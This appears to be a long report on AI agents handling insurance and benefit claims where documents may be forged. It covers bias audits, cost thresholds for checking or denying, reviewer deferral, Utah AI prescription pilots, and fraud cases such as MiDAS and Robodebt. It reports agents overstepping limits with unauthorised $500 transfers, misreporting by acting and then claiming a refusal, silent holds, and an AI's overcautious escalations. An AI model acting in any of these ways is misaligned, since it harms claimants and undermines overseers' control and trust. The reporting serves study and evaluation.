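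In November, Young and Matthews tested language models' decisions about pain and opioid prescriptions (*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, 2026). Across 24 configurations of 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons by race and sex was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The estimates were precise for pain ratings but less so for opioids, where the smaller of the two studies couldn't exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. Depending on the model and its settings, the same kind of patient received the higher opioid dose in anywhere from 6% to 93% of responses. A patient's treatment could therefore depend far more on which model the clinic bought than on the patient's race or sex.

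Young and Matthews also cite Bellibatlu and colleagues, who measured how often a clinical agent changes its action when it gets the same request again. It did so in 8.7% of repeated runs, and in 17.9% when the question was whether to be cautious about a controlled drug. An auditor who runs each version of a file only once could mistake this instability for bias.

### Dialect and writing style

All of these audits use names, and some studies state the person's race outright, but real applicants also reveal things about themselves in how they write. Lukk describes experiments by Hofmann and colleagues (2024) in which models' output about African Americans was positive when race was explicit, but strongly negative when only the dialect of a text conveyed it. Training models on human feedback appeared to widen this gap. An agent that does well in audits using names may therefore still treat a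 claimant's letter in African American English unfairly.

Removing names doesn't remove demographic identity either. Young and Matthews mention a study of nine openly available models in which it still showed in the prose of anonymised résumés. They also cite Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts and found that different signs of the same identity had only partly overlapping effects on models' answers, sometimes in opposite directions. An insurer that tests its agent for bias by changing only names could miss bias related to dialect, or find bias that disappears when the applicant writes differently.

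These results give some reason to worry that agents will distrust people who write in a second language or have a chatbot polish their account, but they don't show that this happens.

### Suspicion of forgery itself

None of these audits tests whether a model is quicker to suspect forgery in some people's documents than in others'. They measure who gets help, credit, treatment or a job. An agent could be generous when it rates the need of a claimant with a foreign name, yet still be more likely to suspect that her payslip is forged.

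An insurer could test whether its agent suspects some applicants more than others by using documents it has already confirmed are genuine. It would make copies that differ only in the applicant's name, and separately vary whether the covering letter is written in standard English, a dialect, or a learner's English. The agent would see one file at a time, as it does at work, and decide whether to flag it. Every flag would be a false suspicion, as long as editing the copies left no traces. Some copies should differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby, and each copy should go through the agent several times, to show how often its answer changes by chance.

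The test needs to be fairly large. If the agent flags 5% of files under one set of names and 7% under another, the insurer needs about 2,200 independent files for each set to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing the same files under both sets of names would usually reduce that number. Computing time is cheap, and unlike a random check on real claims, the test doesn't delay payments to honest claimants.

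The insurer should test the agent with and without a fraud score in the file. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) hides its model's score from human reviewers so that it doesn't influence their judgement. A language model that reads "high risk" at the top of a file may also be more suspicious of an ordinary payslip. If it is, its suspicion is not a warning independent of the score.

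## When to approve, ask, refer or hold

A flag or a fraud score changes how likely forgery seems, but the agent still has to decide what happens to the claim. If it doubts a document, it can usually find out more in several ways instead of paying or refusing right away.

### The agent's options

Suppose a detector flags the £1,200 garage invoice from the earlier examples. The agent can do six things.

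| Option | With the garage invoice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Pay £1,200 now | The money goes to a forger |
| Approve in part or provisionally | Pay £300 now and the rest after a check | The insurer can't recover the £300 |
| Ask for a specific item | Request a bank record of the payment to the garage | An honest claimant doesn't have one and gives up |
| Check with the issuer | Ask the garage for the total | The garage doesn't reply |
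| Refer to a person | Pass the file to a claims handler, with the reason | The file sits in a queue |
| Deny | Refuse the claim | An honest claimant bears the loss |

While the agent asks, checks or refers, the claim is on hold and the claimant gets no money. A hold needs a deadline and someone responsible for the next step, because otherwise it becomes a refusal that nobody has to explain.

Asking for more evidence helps most when honest people can easily provide it and forgers can't. Suppose the agent asks for a bank record of a payment to a garage, and 90% of honest claimants and 20% of forgers could send one. If the record doesn't arrive, the odds of forgery rise by a factor of 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. But if half of honest claimants paid in cash and have no record, the factor is only 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. So the agent should ask how the claimant paid before it treats a missing record as evidence of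 forgery.

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a NatWest agent that asks questions before it routes customers who report fraud, scams or disputed payments. In tests on simulated customers that the researchers built from old phone transcripts, its best version sorted cases 30.6% more accurately than the bank's phone menu. When the bank's own experts played the customers, the gain was 16.0%. The paper doesn't report the underlying accuracy.

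The NatWest agent hands the customer over when it sees signs of vulnerability or when the customer wants to stop. More than 90% of its hand-offs were necessary, and it made more than 90% of the hand-offs that were needed. But it blocks messages that aren't in English. A claims agent with the same filter would shut out some of the people whose paperwork most needs explaining.

### When a check is worth its cost

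An agent can choose between approving, checking and denying by comparing what each would cost on average. The simplest version assumes that a check always settles whether the document is forged. It needs five quantities:

- p is the probability that the document is forged.
- L is the loss from paying a forged claim.
- c is the cost of a check.
- d is the harm of delay to an honest applicant.
- D is the harm of wrongful denial to an honest applicant.

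The average costs are then

approve: p·L

check: c + (1 − p)·d

deny: (1 − p)·D

Checking costs less than approving when p·L > c + (1 − p)·d, which rearranges to

p > (c + d) / (L + d)

Denying without a check costs less than checking when (1 − p)·D < c + (1 − p)·d, or

1 − p < c / (D − d)

For the garage invoice, let L be £1,200, c £25, d £75 and D £3,000. These figures are invented. D is larger than the invoice because someone who can't pay for a repair may lose the use of their car and then their job. The agent should check when p is above 100 / 1,275, or about 7.8%. It should deny without a check only when p is above about 99.1%, which is when the chance that the document is genuine is below 25 / 2,925.

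These two thresholds require very different strengths of evidence. At a base rate of 2%, any sign with a likelihood ratio above about 4 justifies a check, and a flag from the pixel detector DDA had a ratio of 11.9. Denial without a check would require a ratio of about 5,700. Three independent flags as strong as DDA's would have a combined ratio of only about 1,700.

A flagged document had a 19.5% chance of being forged in the earlier calculation. At that probability, the options cost:

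| | Delay costs the applicant £75 | Delay costs the applicant £300 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approve | £234 | £234 |
| Check first | £85 | £267 |
| Deny | £2,415 | £2,415 |

Whether a claim is worth checking also depends on its amount. With d at £75, a flagged claim is worth checking only if it is for more than about £440. An unscreened claim, with a 2% chance of forgery, is worth checking only above about £4,900.

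The insurer bears the loss from paying a forged claim (L) and the cost of a check (c), but the applicant bears the losses from delay (d) and wrongful denial (D), so the insurer's accounts will mostly leave those out. If the insurer ignored delay and counted a wrongful denial as £200, the cost of handling the complaint, it would check claims with more than a 2.1% chance of being forged and deny them without a check above 87.5%. Someone has to put a figure on the applicant's losses, because leaving them out treats them as zero.

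The formulas also treat everyone with a forged document as a cheat. The claimant whose AI tool changed £380 to £880 on her lens receipt is still owed £380, so denying her claim does harm that the formulas leave out.

The thresholds also depend on p being a real probability. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that extracts facts from insurance files. It is allowed to answer "unknown", must cite evidence for each answer, and scores its own confidence. The researchers warn that these measures can't fully prevent answers that are coherent but wrong. For live use, they recommend comparing the confidence scores with how often the system is right. An agent that reports an 8% chance of forgery needs the same comparison before anyone relies on a 7.8% threshold.

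### When the check settles nothing

Some garages never reply. If a check settles the matter only with probability s, and the agent would otherwise approve, the threshold for checking becomes

p > (c + d) / (s·L + d)

This assumes that checks on genuine and forged invoices are equally likely to go unanswered. If four checks in ten get an answer, the threshold rises from 7.8% to 18%. If one in ten does, it rises to 51%, and on these figures the agent should pay a flagged claim without the check, because checking would delay honest people and rarely catch anyone.

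If no check is possible, only approval and denial remain. Approval costs less when p·L < (1 − p)·D, or

p < D / (L + D)

With the same figures, refusing is better than paying only when the probability of forgery is above 71.4%. Some claims that are more likely forged than genuine would therefore be paid, because the calculation treats a wrongful denial as two and a half times as harmful as paying a forged claim. A policy of paying such claims would attract more forgeries, so it would be better to find another check that works, such as inspecting the repaired car. Still, the calculation shows that a missing reply does little to justify a refusal.

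### Applicants who cannot wait

For someone who needs the car to get to work, or whose rent is due, delay may cost £300 rather than £75. The threshold for checking then rises to 325 / 1,500, or about 21.7%. A flagged claim with a 19.5% chance of forgery falls below it, so the agent should pay. The more a delay would hurt honest applicants, the stronger the evidence should be before the agent imposes one, even though urgency is often treated as a warning sign.

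One objection is that forgers will also say they can't wait. In a group of 1,000 flagged claims from people in urgent need, 195 would be forged and 805 genuine. Only 28 more forgeries would push the forged share above 21.7%, the point at which the agent would have to start checking again. Honest people would then have to wait because forgers had imitated them.

Part payment makes this much harder to exploit. Say that an immediate £300 covers the urgent need and reduces the harm of waiting for the rest from £300 to £75. The average cost of paying £300 and checking the remainder is

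c + (1 − p)·75 + p·300

if the insurer never recovers an advance from a forger. At 19.5% this comes to about £144, compared with £234 for paying in full and £267 for a full hold. Part payment is the cheapest of the three whenever p is between 10.3% and 42.9%. The number of forgeries in the group could triple, from 195 to about 600, before a full hold became cheaper.

An advance can still attract people who want only the £300, so the insurer might allow one at a time for each verified identity. It could also pay the garage directly, into an account it has confirmed independently, so that a claimant who forged the amount would gain little without the garage's help. A benefit office could pay rent to a landlord in the same way. The agent should judge urgency first from what it already knows, such as whether the policy covers the household's only car, because asking for proof of hardship adds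 another document that honest people may not have.

### Referring uncertain cases

A simpler rule, which researchers call selective classification or abstention, lets the model decide when it is confident and refers the other cases to people. It lets the model decide at a 95% chance of forgery as well as at 5%, because the model is equally confident in both cases. For the garage invoice with the ordinary delay, an agent following this rule would deny at 95% without checking, even though denying would cost £150 on average and checking about £29.

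Letting a model abstain can also widen the accuracy gap between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets of photos, texts and X-rays by measuring accuracy on only the cases where models were most confident. When a model judging whether one sentence follows from another answered only half the cases, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest accuracy and from 77% to 95% for the next-lowest. Accuracy improved for every group, but the gap between these two grew from 12 points to 20.

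In a collection of celebrity photos, the more confident the model was about people in the worst-served group, the more often it was wrong. Models can become confidently wrong when they learn a shortcut. In the X-ray task, models had to detect fluid around the lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model that learns to look for the tube will miss patients who have fluid but no tube, and who may not have been treated yet.

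A document checker could go wrong in the same way with certificates from a country it has rarely seen. Out of 100 genuine certificates, it might confidently accept 30, confidently call 30 forged, and be unsure about 40, of which it would judge 28 correctly if it had to decide. If it decides all 100 itself, it is right about 58. If it refers the 40 to a human reviewer, it is right about 30 of the remaining 60, or half. The 30 people it wrongly accuses get no human review, because it refers only the cases it is unsure about.

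The models in these tests were small and are now old, but the problem doesn't depend on their size. When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before letting them abstain, abstention improved accuracy for each group. That training requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and insurers and benefit offices often don't have that information.

Referrals can also affect some groups more than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that models' predictions tend to be least certain for under-represented groups. If an agent refers 10% of honest applicants in one group and 30% in another, and each referral costs the applicant £75 in delay, honest applicants lose an average of £7.50 in the first group and £22.50 in the second. This can happen even if human reviewers treat every file referred to them fairly.

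### Choosing who should review a case

Learned deferral is more selective because it also predicts whether a person would do better on the case, rather than relying only on the model's uncertainty. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024) train a model to estimate how likely each reviewer is to make a mistake on each case. A second program then assigns the cases to minimize the total cost of errors without giving anyone more work than they can handle. Missed fraud and false alarms have different costs in this calculation.

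An invented example shows why the program evaluates all the cases together. Anna and Ben can each take one case, and the figures are the expected costs of their errors.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---:|---:|
| Foreign hospital bill | £20 | £30 |
| Garage invoice | £10 | £45 |

If the hospital bill arrives first and goes to Anna, who is better at it than Ben, Ben has to take the invoice and the total cost is £65. Giving Ben the hospital bill and Anna the invoice would cost £40 in total.

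In fraud detection tests with teams of nine synthetic reviewers, the method cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. Fraud researchers often simulate reviewers because real decisions are expensive to collect. *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset for such tests, has 50 simulated analysts, and the researchers could set their skill, workload limits and bias towards a protected group. But real reviewers' mistakes are harder to learn, because the organisation often never finds out which applicants were honest. A system trained on past decisions could send migrants' files to the reviewer who rejects the most migrants and record this as a saving.

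### Whether agents know when to stop

These rules all assume that the agent recognises when it shouldn't go ahead. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should finish one but refuse or ask a question in the other. For example, an agent has to confirm that a file is the approved 2024 version, but in one of the two tasks the official registry lists the approved version as 2025.

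Each pair of tasks had one the agent should complete and one where it should hold back. An agent scored only if it got both right, so always acting or always refusing would score zero. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but held back in only 59.1% of those where they should have. Opus 4.7 was the only model that was better at holding back than at completing tasks.

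Of the eight categories, the models did worst on conflicting evidence, as in the registry example, with an average score of 28%. They did best, at 67%, when they lacked a tool that the task required. This is a bad pattern for claims work, where an agent should stop if a payslip disagrees with an employer's record. The models weren't noticeably more careful when their actions would change something, such as sending money, than when they were only writing a report.

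In runs where the agents should have held back, they did so properly 59.9% of the time. In 19.7% of these runs they carried on. In another 17.8% they took no action but never told the user that anything was wrong, which at an insurer would leave a claim on hold without anyone knowing. In the remaining 2.6%, the agent acted and then reported that it had refused. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made some unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing.

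Stronger models have come out since, but greater ability alone may not fix this. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back than earlier ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at finishing tasks but worse at stopping. Each model attempted each task only once, and GPT-5.4, one of the tested models, also judged the written answers.

The test also gives a refusal and a question the same score, but they are very different for a claimant. An agent that refuses when it could have asked for a clearer photo has denied a claim that one message might have settled. An insurer would have to score the two separately. It can also have ordinary software block the payment until the result of the required check is recorded, rather than rely on the agent to withhold it.

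### What human reviewers add

A referral helps only if the reviewer can do something the agent can't. The loan reviewers in the earlier study passed most of the forged files, so a person who just looks at the same page is a weak check. A claims handler can call the garage, arrange an inspection or accept unusual evidence, but needs the time and authority to do these things.

People also tend to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. This makes agreement between the agent and its reviewers hard to interpret, because careless reviewing can raise the agreement rate and make the agent look better. If ten of 100 recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who judges every case independently and correctly agrees with 90. A reviewer who approves half of them without thinking and reads the rest properly catches about five of the mistakes and agrees with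 about 95.

Public figures on how people review agents' decisions on claims are hard to find. The closest come from Utah, where Doctronic's AI handles prescription renewals for about 190 common medications. During the first phase, a physician reviewed every case. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

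In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the case. The figure rose to 97% when a renewal counted as appropriate if either physician accepted it, so the second physician must have agreed with the AI in about two thirds of the disputed cases. That may mean the first physicians were too strict. But no second physician reviewed the 91% that the first had approved, so the second review could only raise the AI's score.

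Physicians also judged 31% of the AI's escalations for clinical reasons "overly cautious". If the same share applies to all the requests it didn't approve, nearly 9% of all patients faced a needless delay. Slides from the State of Utah describe the system's overcaution as good and report that clinicians agreed with it as often as with each other. Some caution is sensible in a new system, but it may not help a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets. The sample was small and the company's own physicians reviewed it, though the state has started an independent evaluation.

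Reviewers are less likely to defer to the agent if they can't see its opinion. The UK's benefits department hides its fraud model's scores from reviewers. *Unequal Uncertainty* models a partial version, in which reviewers see the prediction only when the model's confidence is high and otherwise decide alone. This withholds the least reliable advice, but reviewers may still defer to confident mistakes, such as the 30 certificates wrongly judged to be forged.

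*FiFAR* notes that showing the advice may make fraud reviewers faster and more accurate. A reasonable compromise is for reviewers to record their own view before seeing the agent's evidence. They should see "the total differs from the garage's reply" rather than "high risk", because they can check the reply.

A backlog can change which cases are worth referring. DDA would flag about 609 of 10,000 documents. If that many arrive each month and handlers can finish 400 checks, the backlog grows by 209 a month, and after six months a new case waits about three months. Handlers will be tempted to hurry. If the longer wait costs honest claimants £300 instead of £75, the threshold for a check rises to 21.7%, and a flag alone no longer justifies one. An insurer that keeps referring the same cases is using a threshold calculated for a shorter wait.

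### Utah's staged oversight

Utah began a pilot in October 2026 that reduces human review in stages. Nolla Health's AI issues first prescriptions for mild or moderate acne to adults, based on face scans and a questionnaire. It can prescribe only topical treatments approved in advance. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, each day. Physicians then check a weekly sample until the pilot ends in October 2027.

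The company describes the process a little differently, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). Two physicians independently approve each of the first 100, the next stage covers up to 500 patients with reviews at least weekly, and the final sample is 10% each month. Physicians also review every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move to the next stage, the AI needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

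The restrictions on what the AI may do are the strongest part of the design. A wrong acne cream usually does limited harm, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients who don't improve go to a clinician. The numerical targets provide less assurance. If the AI and physicians agree on 95 of 100 patients, the true rate of agreement could be from about 89% to 98%. If none of the 100 has a serious adverse event, the real risk could still be as high as 3%. In the final stage, if ten prescriptions in a month were seriously wrong, a 10% sample would have a 35% chance of missing all of them.

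The agreement target also has the problem described above, since physicians approve a prescription that the AI has already written. In a separate pilot, in which the company Legion renews psychiatric medication, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first 250. If clinicians agree with each other only about nine times in ten, as the Doctronic results suggest, even an excellent system could miss that target unless the cases were much easier or the reviewers deferred to it. It would be more informative to measure agreement with physicians who decide before seeing the AI's answer, though the target would have to be lower.

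Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that in such pilots human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That is fair, but careless continuous review may protect patients less than review of a well-designed sample. Utah has also kept some ways to reach a person at every stage. Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) says that Doctronic's AI must escalate when information conflicts, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for a physician. Conflicting information was the situation agents handled worst in Liu and colleagues' test.

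Liability also matters because it makes a company bear some of the harm its mistakes do to others. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, found Doctronic's contract unclear about the company's accountability for prescribing errors. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla's terms of service from disclaiming liability for harm from the AI's output.

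An insurer could introduce a claims agent in similar stages, but it would learn little about forgery from the early ones. If 2% of claims included a forged document, the first 100 claims would contain about two forgeries and the next 500 about ten. The insurer could learn from those stages whether the agent treats honest people badly, but it would have to add its own test forgeries to find out whether the agent catches them.

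### Thresholds that forgers can learn

A fixed threshold works only until forgers find out where it is. If an agent pays every flagged claim below £440 without a check, forgers will submit invoices for £430. They could find the limit without inside information by submitting repeated claims and halving the possible range each time. About nine attempts would locate a limit between £0 and £5,000 to within £10.

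Every threshold in this section depends on p, the probability of forgery, which the insurer estimates from past cases. Once many forgers start claiming just below the limit, p rises there and the old calculation no longer holds. The insurer can detect this by comparing the number of claims just below the limit with the number just above it. A surplus below is a reason to move the limit, but it is weak evidence against any one claimant, because garages also like round prices and honest people sometimes claim less to avoid a delay.

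The agent can tell an applicant which document is missing without revealing a score or the amount that triggers a check. This secrecy helps only for a while, because garages and claims advisers see many outcomes and will work out the pattern. Checking claims at random, with a probability that rises gradually with the amount, is harder to exploit than a sharp limit, because a forger who gets a £430 claim through can't assume that another claim for that amount will go unchecked.

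Below the limit, the random checks described earlier can also deter forgers. If a forger gains G when a claim gets through and loses F when caught, and every check exposes the forgery, forging doesn't pay when the chance q of a check satisfies

q > G / (G + F)

To deter forged claims of £430, the insurer would have to check about 18% of claims if the penalty were equivalent to a £2,000 loss for the forger, but only about 4% if it were equivalent to £10,000. Most of these checks can come after payment. But a gang that uses stolen identities loses almost nothing when one claim fails, so random checks won't deter it. The insurer has a better chance of finding the gang by looking for bank accounts, phones or garages that several supposedly unrelated claims share.

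An agent can give different answers to the same file, so a forger may succeed by resubmitting it. If an agent accepts a particular forgery one time in ten, a forger who submits it seven times has a 52% chance of getting it accepted at least once. The software should link repeated submissions and treat them as one case. It shouldn't treat the repetition itself as suspicious, because honest people also resend a receipt when the first photo was blurred.

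## What an agent needs before it denies a claim or alleges fraud

If a claim still looks doubtful after the agent has asked for more evidence and contacted the document's issuer, the organisation may refuse to pay. The reason it gives can matter as much as the refusal. A claimant who is told she hasn't shown what her repair cost can send more evidence. If the insurer accuses her of forging the invoice, she may lose her policy, struggle to buy another, and have to deal with the police.

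### Four conclusions and what each requires

Suppose a claimant sends a garage invoice for £4,200. An agent could reach four conclusions against her, and each requires different evidence.

| Conclusion | Meaning | Evidence needed | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entitlement unproved | The whole file doesn't show a £4,200 loss | None against her, because she has to prove her loss | No payment until she sends more |
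| Document unreliable | The invoice is too doubtful to count | A specific reason for doubt, such as figures that don't add up | A decision based on the other evidence |
| Document forged | The garage didn't issue the invoice in this form | Positive proof, such as the garage's copy showing £1,200 | A request for her explanation |
| Fraud | She knew the invoice was false and meant to gain from it | Evidence of what she knew and intended | Loss of the claim, penalties or prosecution |

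In most civil disputes, whoever has to prove a fact must show it is more likely true than not. But many American states require "clear and convincing" evidence of civil fraud, which is a higher standard, and criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

A single flag from the pixel detector DDA meets none of these standards, since it left only a 19.5% chance of forgery in the earlier example. Two independent flags would raise the chance to about 74%, but an insurer that accused everyone in that position of forgery would be wrong about 26 people in every 100. Fraud is less likely than forgery, because the claimant must also have known:

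chance of fraud = chance of forgery × chance that she knew, if it is forged

If claimants who sent forged documents knew about the forgery 65% of the time (an invented figure), the chance of fraud would be 0.74 × 0.65, or about 48%. The other 35% of the time, a garage, a broker or an AI tool changed the document without telling them. An agent that copied the 74% chance of forgery into a field labelled "fraud" would make an accusation that is more likely wrong than right.

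### Refusing to rely on a document

British immigration tribunals often have to decide cases on documents that nobody can check. Their main guidance is the Immigration Appeal Tribunal's decision in *Ahmed (Tanveer) (Documents Unreliable and forged)* (2002). Tanveer Ahmed, an asylum seeker from Pakistan, said the police wanted him over a murder, and produced a police report and an arrest warrant. The Home Office called them forgeries without having examined them. Ahmed's lawyer argued that the Home Office therefore had to prove they were forged.

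The tribunal disagreed, holding that a claimant has to show that a document is reliable and that the decision maker should weigh it with all the other evidence. Officials should allege forgery only rarely, and only with strong evidence. If they fail to prove forgery, the document doesn't automatically become reliable. The tribunal also treated who issued a document and whether its contents are true as separate questions, because in some countries people can buy a certificate with false contents from the proper office.

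This approach lets an agent write "the invoice conflicts with the garage's reply, so this decision does not rely on it" without accusing anyone. But the tribunal also said the Home Office generally had no duty to make detailed enquiries, and an insurer that copied this could discount every document it hadn't bothered to check. Having one document discounted can hurt an insurance claimant more than an asylum seeker, because she usually has to show that her loss more likely than not happened, while an asylum seeker needs to show only a reasonable likelihood of danger.

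A later ruling, the Upper Tribunal's *QC (verification of documents; Mibanga duty) China* (2021), requires officials to check a document themselves only in rare cases, when it is central to the claim, is easy to authenticate, and would leave little to argue about once authenticated. If officials don't check such a document, they can't dispute that it is authentic, though they may still question what it says. The ruling discusses a case in which Belgium dismissed emailed refugee records as easy to falsify, when a simple enquiry to the UN refugee agency would have settled the matter. A call to a garage is often just as simple, so an insurer could require its agent to make one before discounting an invoice that decides the claim.

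An agent that sets a document aside must still decide the claim on the remaining evidence. In Ahmed's case, the first judge went on to consider whether his story could be true even if the papers were false. The tribunal approved of this approach, though Ahmed still lost. In an insurance claim, a claimant with an unreliable £4,200 invoice might also have a bank record of paying £1,200 and a visibly repaired car. That evidence would support paying her £1,200 unless the insurer could prove fraud.

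### A false document behind a true claim

Under English law, the man in the earlier example who lost his lens receipt and generated a new one would probably keep his claim, because of the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Versloot Dredging BV v HDI Gerling Industrie Versicherung AG* (2016).

In January 2010, seawater flooded the engine room of a cargo ship and wrecked its main engine. A manager, frustrated by the insurers' delay, told their solicitors that the crew had reported hearing an alarm but couldn't deal with the leak in heavy weather. He believed this theory, but the crew had told him no such thing. The policy covered the damage whether or not the story was true, but the trial judge ruled, with regret, that the owners had forfeited their claim of about €3.2 million because of the lie. The Supreme Court restored the claim by four votes to one.

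Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, called this a "collateral lie", meaning one that turns out to be irrelevant to the claimant's right to the money. But a claimant who knowingly exaggerates, for example by changing a £1,200 invoice to £4,200, loses the whole claim, including the genuine £1,200. Under the Insurance Act 2015, the insurer can also recover anything it has already paid on that claim and end the policy from the date of the fraud. The claimant whose AI tool altered her lens receipt without her noticing should keep her claim, because she has not been dishonest.

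Lord Mance, who dissented, argued that people tell such lies because they fear their claim is weak. A court may find years later that the claim was sound, but the insurer has to decide before anyone knows this, and many lies are never discovered. He thought that without forfeiture, claimants have little to lose by lying and may gain if the lie isn't discovered. He also argued that if a court can uphold a claim supported by a lie because the claim turns out to be valid, it should logically also uphold the valid part of an exaggerated claim.

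The majority replied that the claimant gains only what the insurer already owed, so losing all of it is disproportionate. A liar also faces other penalties, such as being disbelieved about everything else, paying legal costs and paying more for insurance. The old rule also had odd results. A claimant could lose a claim over a lie she had corrected before any payment, yet the rule didn't apply to lies told after a court case had begun. Lord Toulson noted that there was no evidence about how common such lies are or how well different penalties deter them.

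Courts elsewhere have disagreed about similar cases. In South Australia, a policyholder had a real break-in at home but damaged the door further before photographing it, and the court still made the insurer pay. A court in Victoria later called that decision wrong and let an insurer reject the claim of a woman who blamed thieves for a crash when her son had been driving, even though the policy covered him.

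A director of the Association of British Insurers said the Supreme Court's ruling "flies in the face" of efforts against fraud, according to CPB Law's *Fraudulent devices and collateral lies*. The law firm CMS's note *Insurance* suggests that insurers add forfeiture clauses to their policies, but warns that these may be open to challenge as unreasonable.

The majority's rule seems better suited to agents. Software that checks every sentence of a claimant's account against other records will find more small untruths than a busy claims handler would, and under a forfeiture rule each one could let the insurer avoid paying anything on a valid claim. Lying is also a less one-sided bet than Lord Mance suggested. The man with the generated receipt still has to prove that he bought the lens, and once the agent sets the receipt aside, he needs a bank record or the shop's confirmation. Lord Mance's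 argument is strongest when the claimant is the only source for the facts.

### Michigan: a mismatch became a fraud finding

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to compare claimants' reports with employers' reports. A mismatch can be a sign of overpayment, but MiDAS went further and determined that claimants had lied, often without anyone examining their intent. Northern Express describes a woman whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, but the employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and MiDAS treated the difference as fraud.

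The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed the cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. It published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, followed by an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

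The agency reversed about 70% of the findings overall. The 93% figure often cited in accounts of MiDAS covers only an early batch, in which the agency reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

In most of the reversed cases, the agency still believed the claimant had received too much money but found no intent to defraud. MiDAS may therefore have been right about many overpayments, but it was wrong to treat an overpayment as proof of dishonesty. Investigators also did badly, since the agency reversed 44% of the findings they had worked on. The two kinds of case may have differed in difficulty, so the gap between the 85% and 44% reversal rates doesn't measure how much the investigators helped.

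Appeals corrected few of these mistakes. The Associated Press (2017) reported the state auditor's finding that only 8% of computer-made fraud findings were upheld on appeal. But the agency counted 4,955 cases resolved on appeal, about 7% of the total. Some people never saw the accusation. Teddy Broe's notices went to an online account he had stopped using because he no longer claimed benefits. The agency charged him more than $8,000 and seized his tax refunds before it reversed its decision.

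Another claimant, Grant Bauserman, protested a demand for $19,910 on time, but the agency still took his tax refund. It cancelled the demand almost ten months after issuing it. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed both men to sue the state for damages.

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* (October 2015) told every state that only agency staff, not automated systems, may make findings of fraud, because these findings require judgements about credibility and intent.

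### Australia: an average became a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed because it often had no good evidence that a person had been overpaid. It took the person's annual income from tax office records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight while on benefits.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and spends 13 fortnights on a benefit of A$500. The annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit stops at that income, the calculation produces a debt of 13 × A$500 = A$6,500, although the person reported everything correctly and owes nothing. (The amounts are invented.)

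The government then left people to disprove the debt. In a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the royal commission that investigated the scheme criticised officials for expecting people to prove their earnings from up to five years earlier. The commission also concluded that some people had paid debts they didn't owe because they were unable, "practically or psychologically", to disprove them, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023).

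Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, as reported in Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. After several class actions, the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion by June 2026, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

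Under the U.S. Department of Labor's *Attachment to UIPL No. 01-16, Change 1*, a state unemployment agency that has only quarterly wage totals may not spread them over individual weeks. If it knows the pay for a period of up to a month, it may average that, but only after asking both the employer and the claimant for weekly figures. It must then tell the claimant and allow a rebuttal. An AI agent that estimates income from a few payslips could follow the same steps.

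### The Netherlands: small gaps, full repayment

The Dutch tax office paid childcare benefit in advance and checked some families later. A model scored applications for risk, and staff examined those with high scores. For years, the model took into account whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax office €2.75 million.

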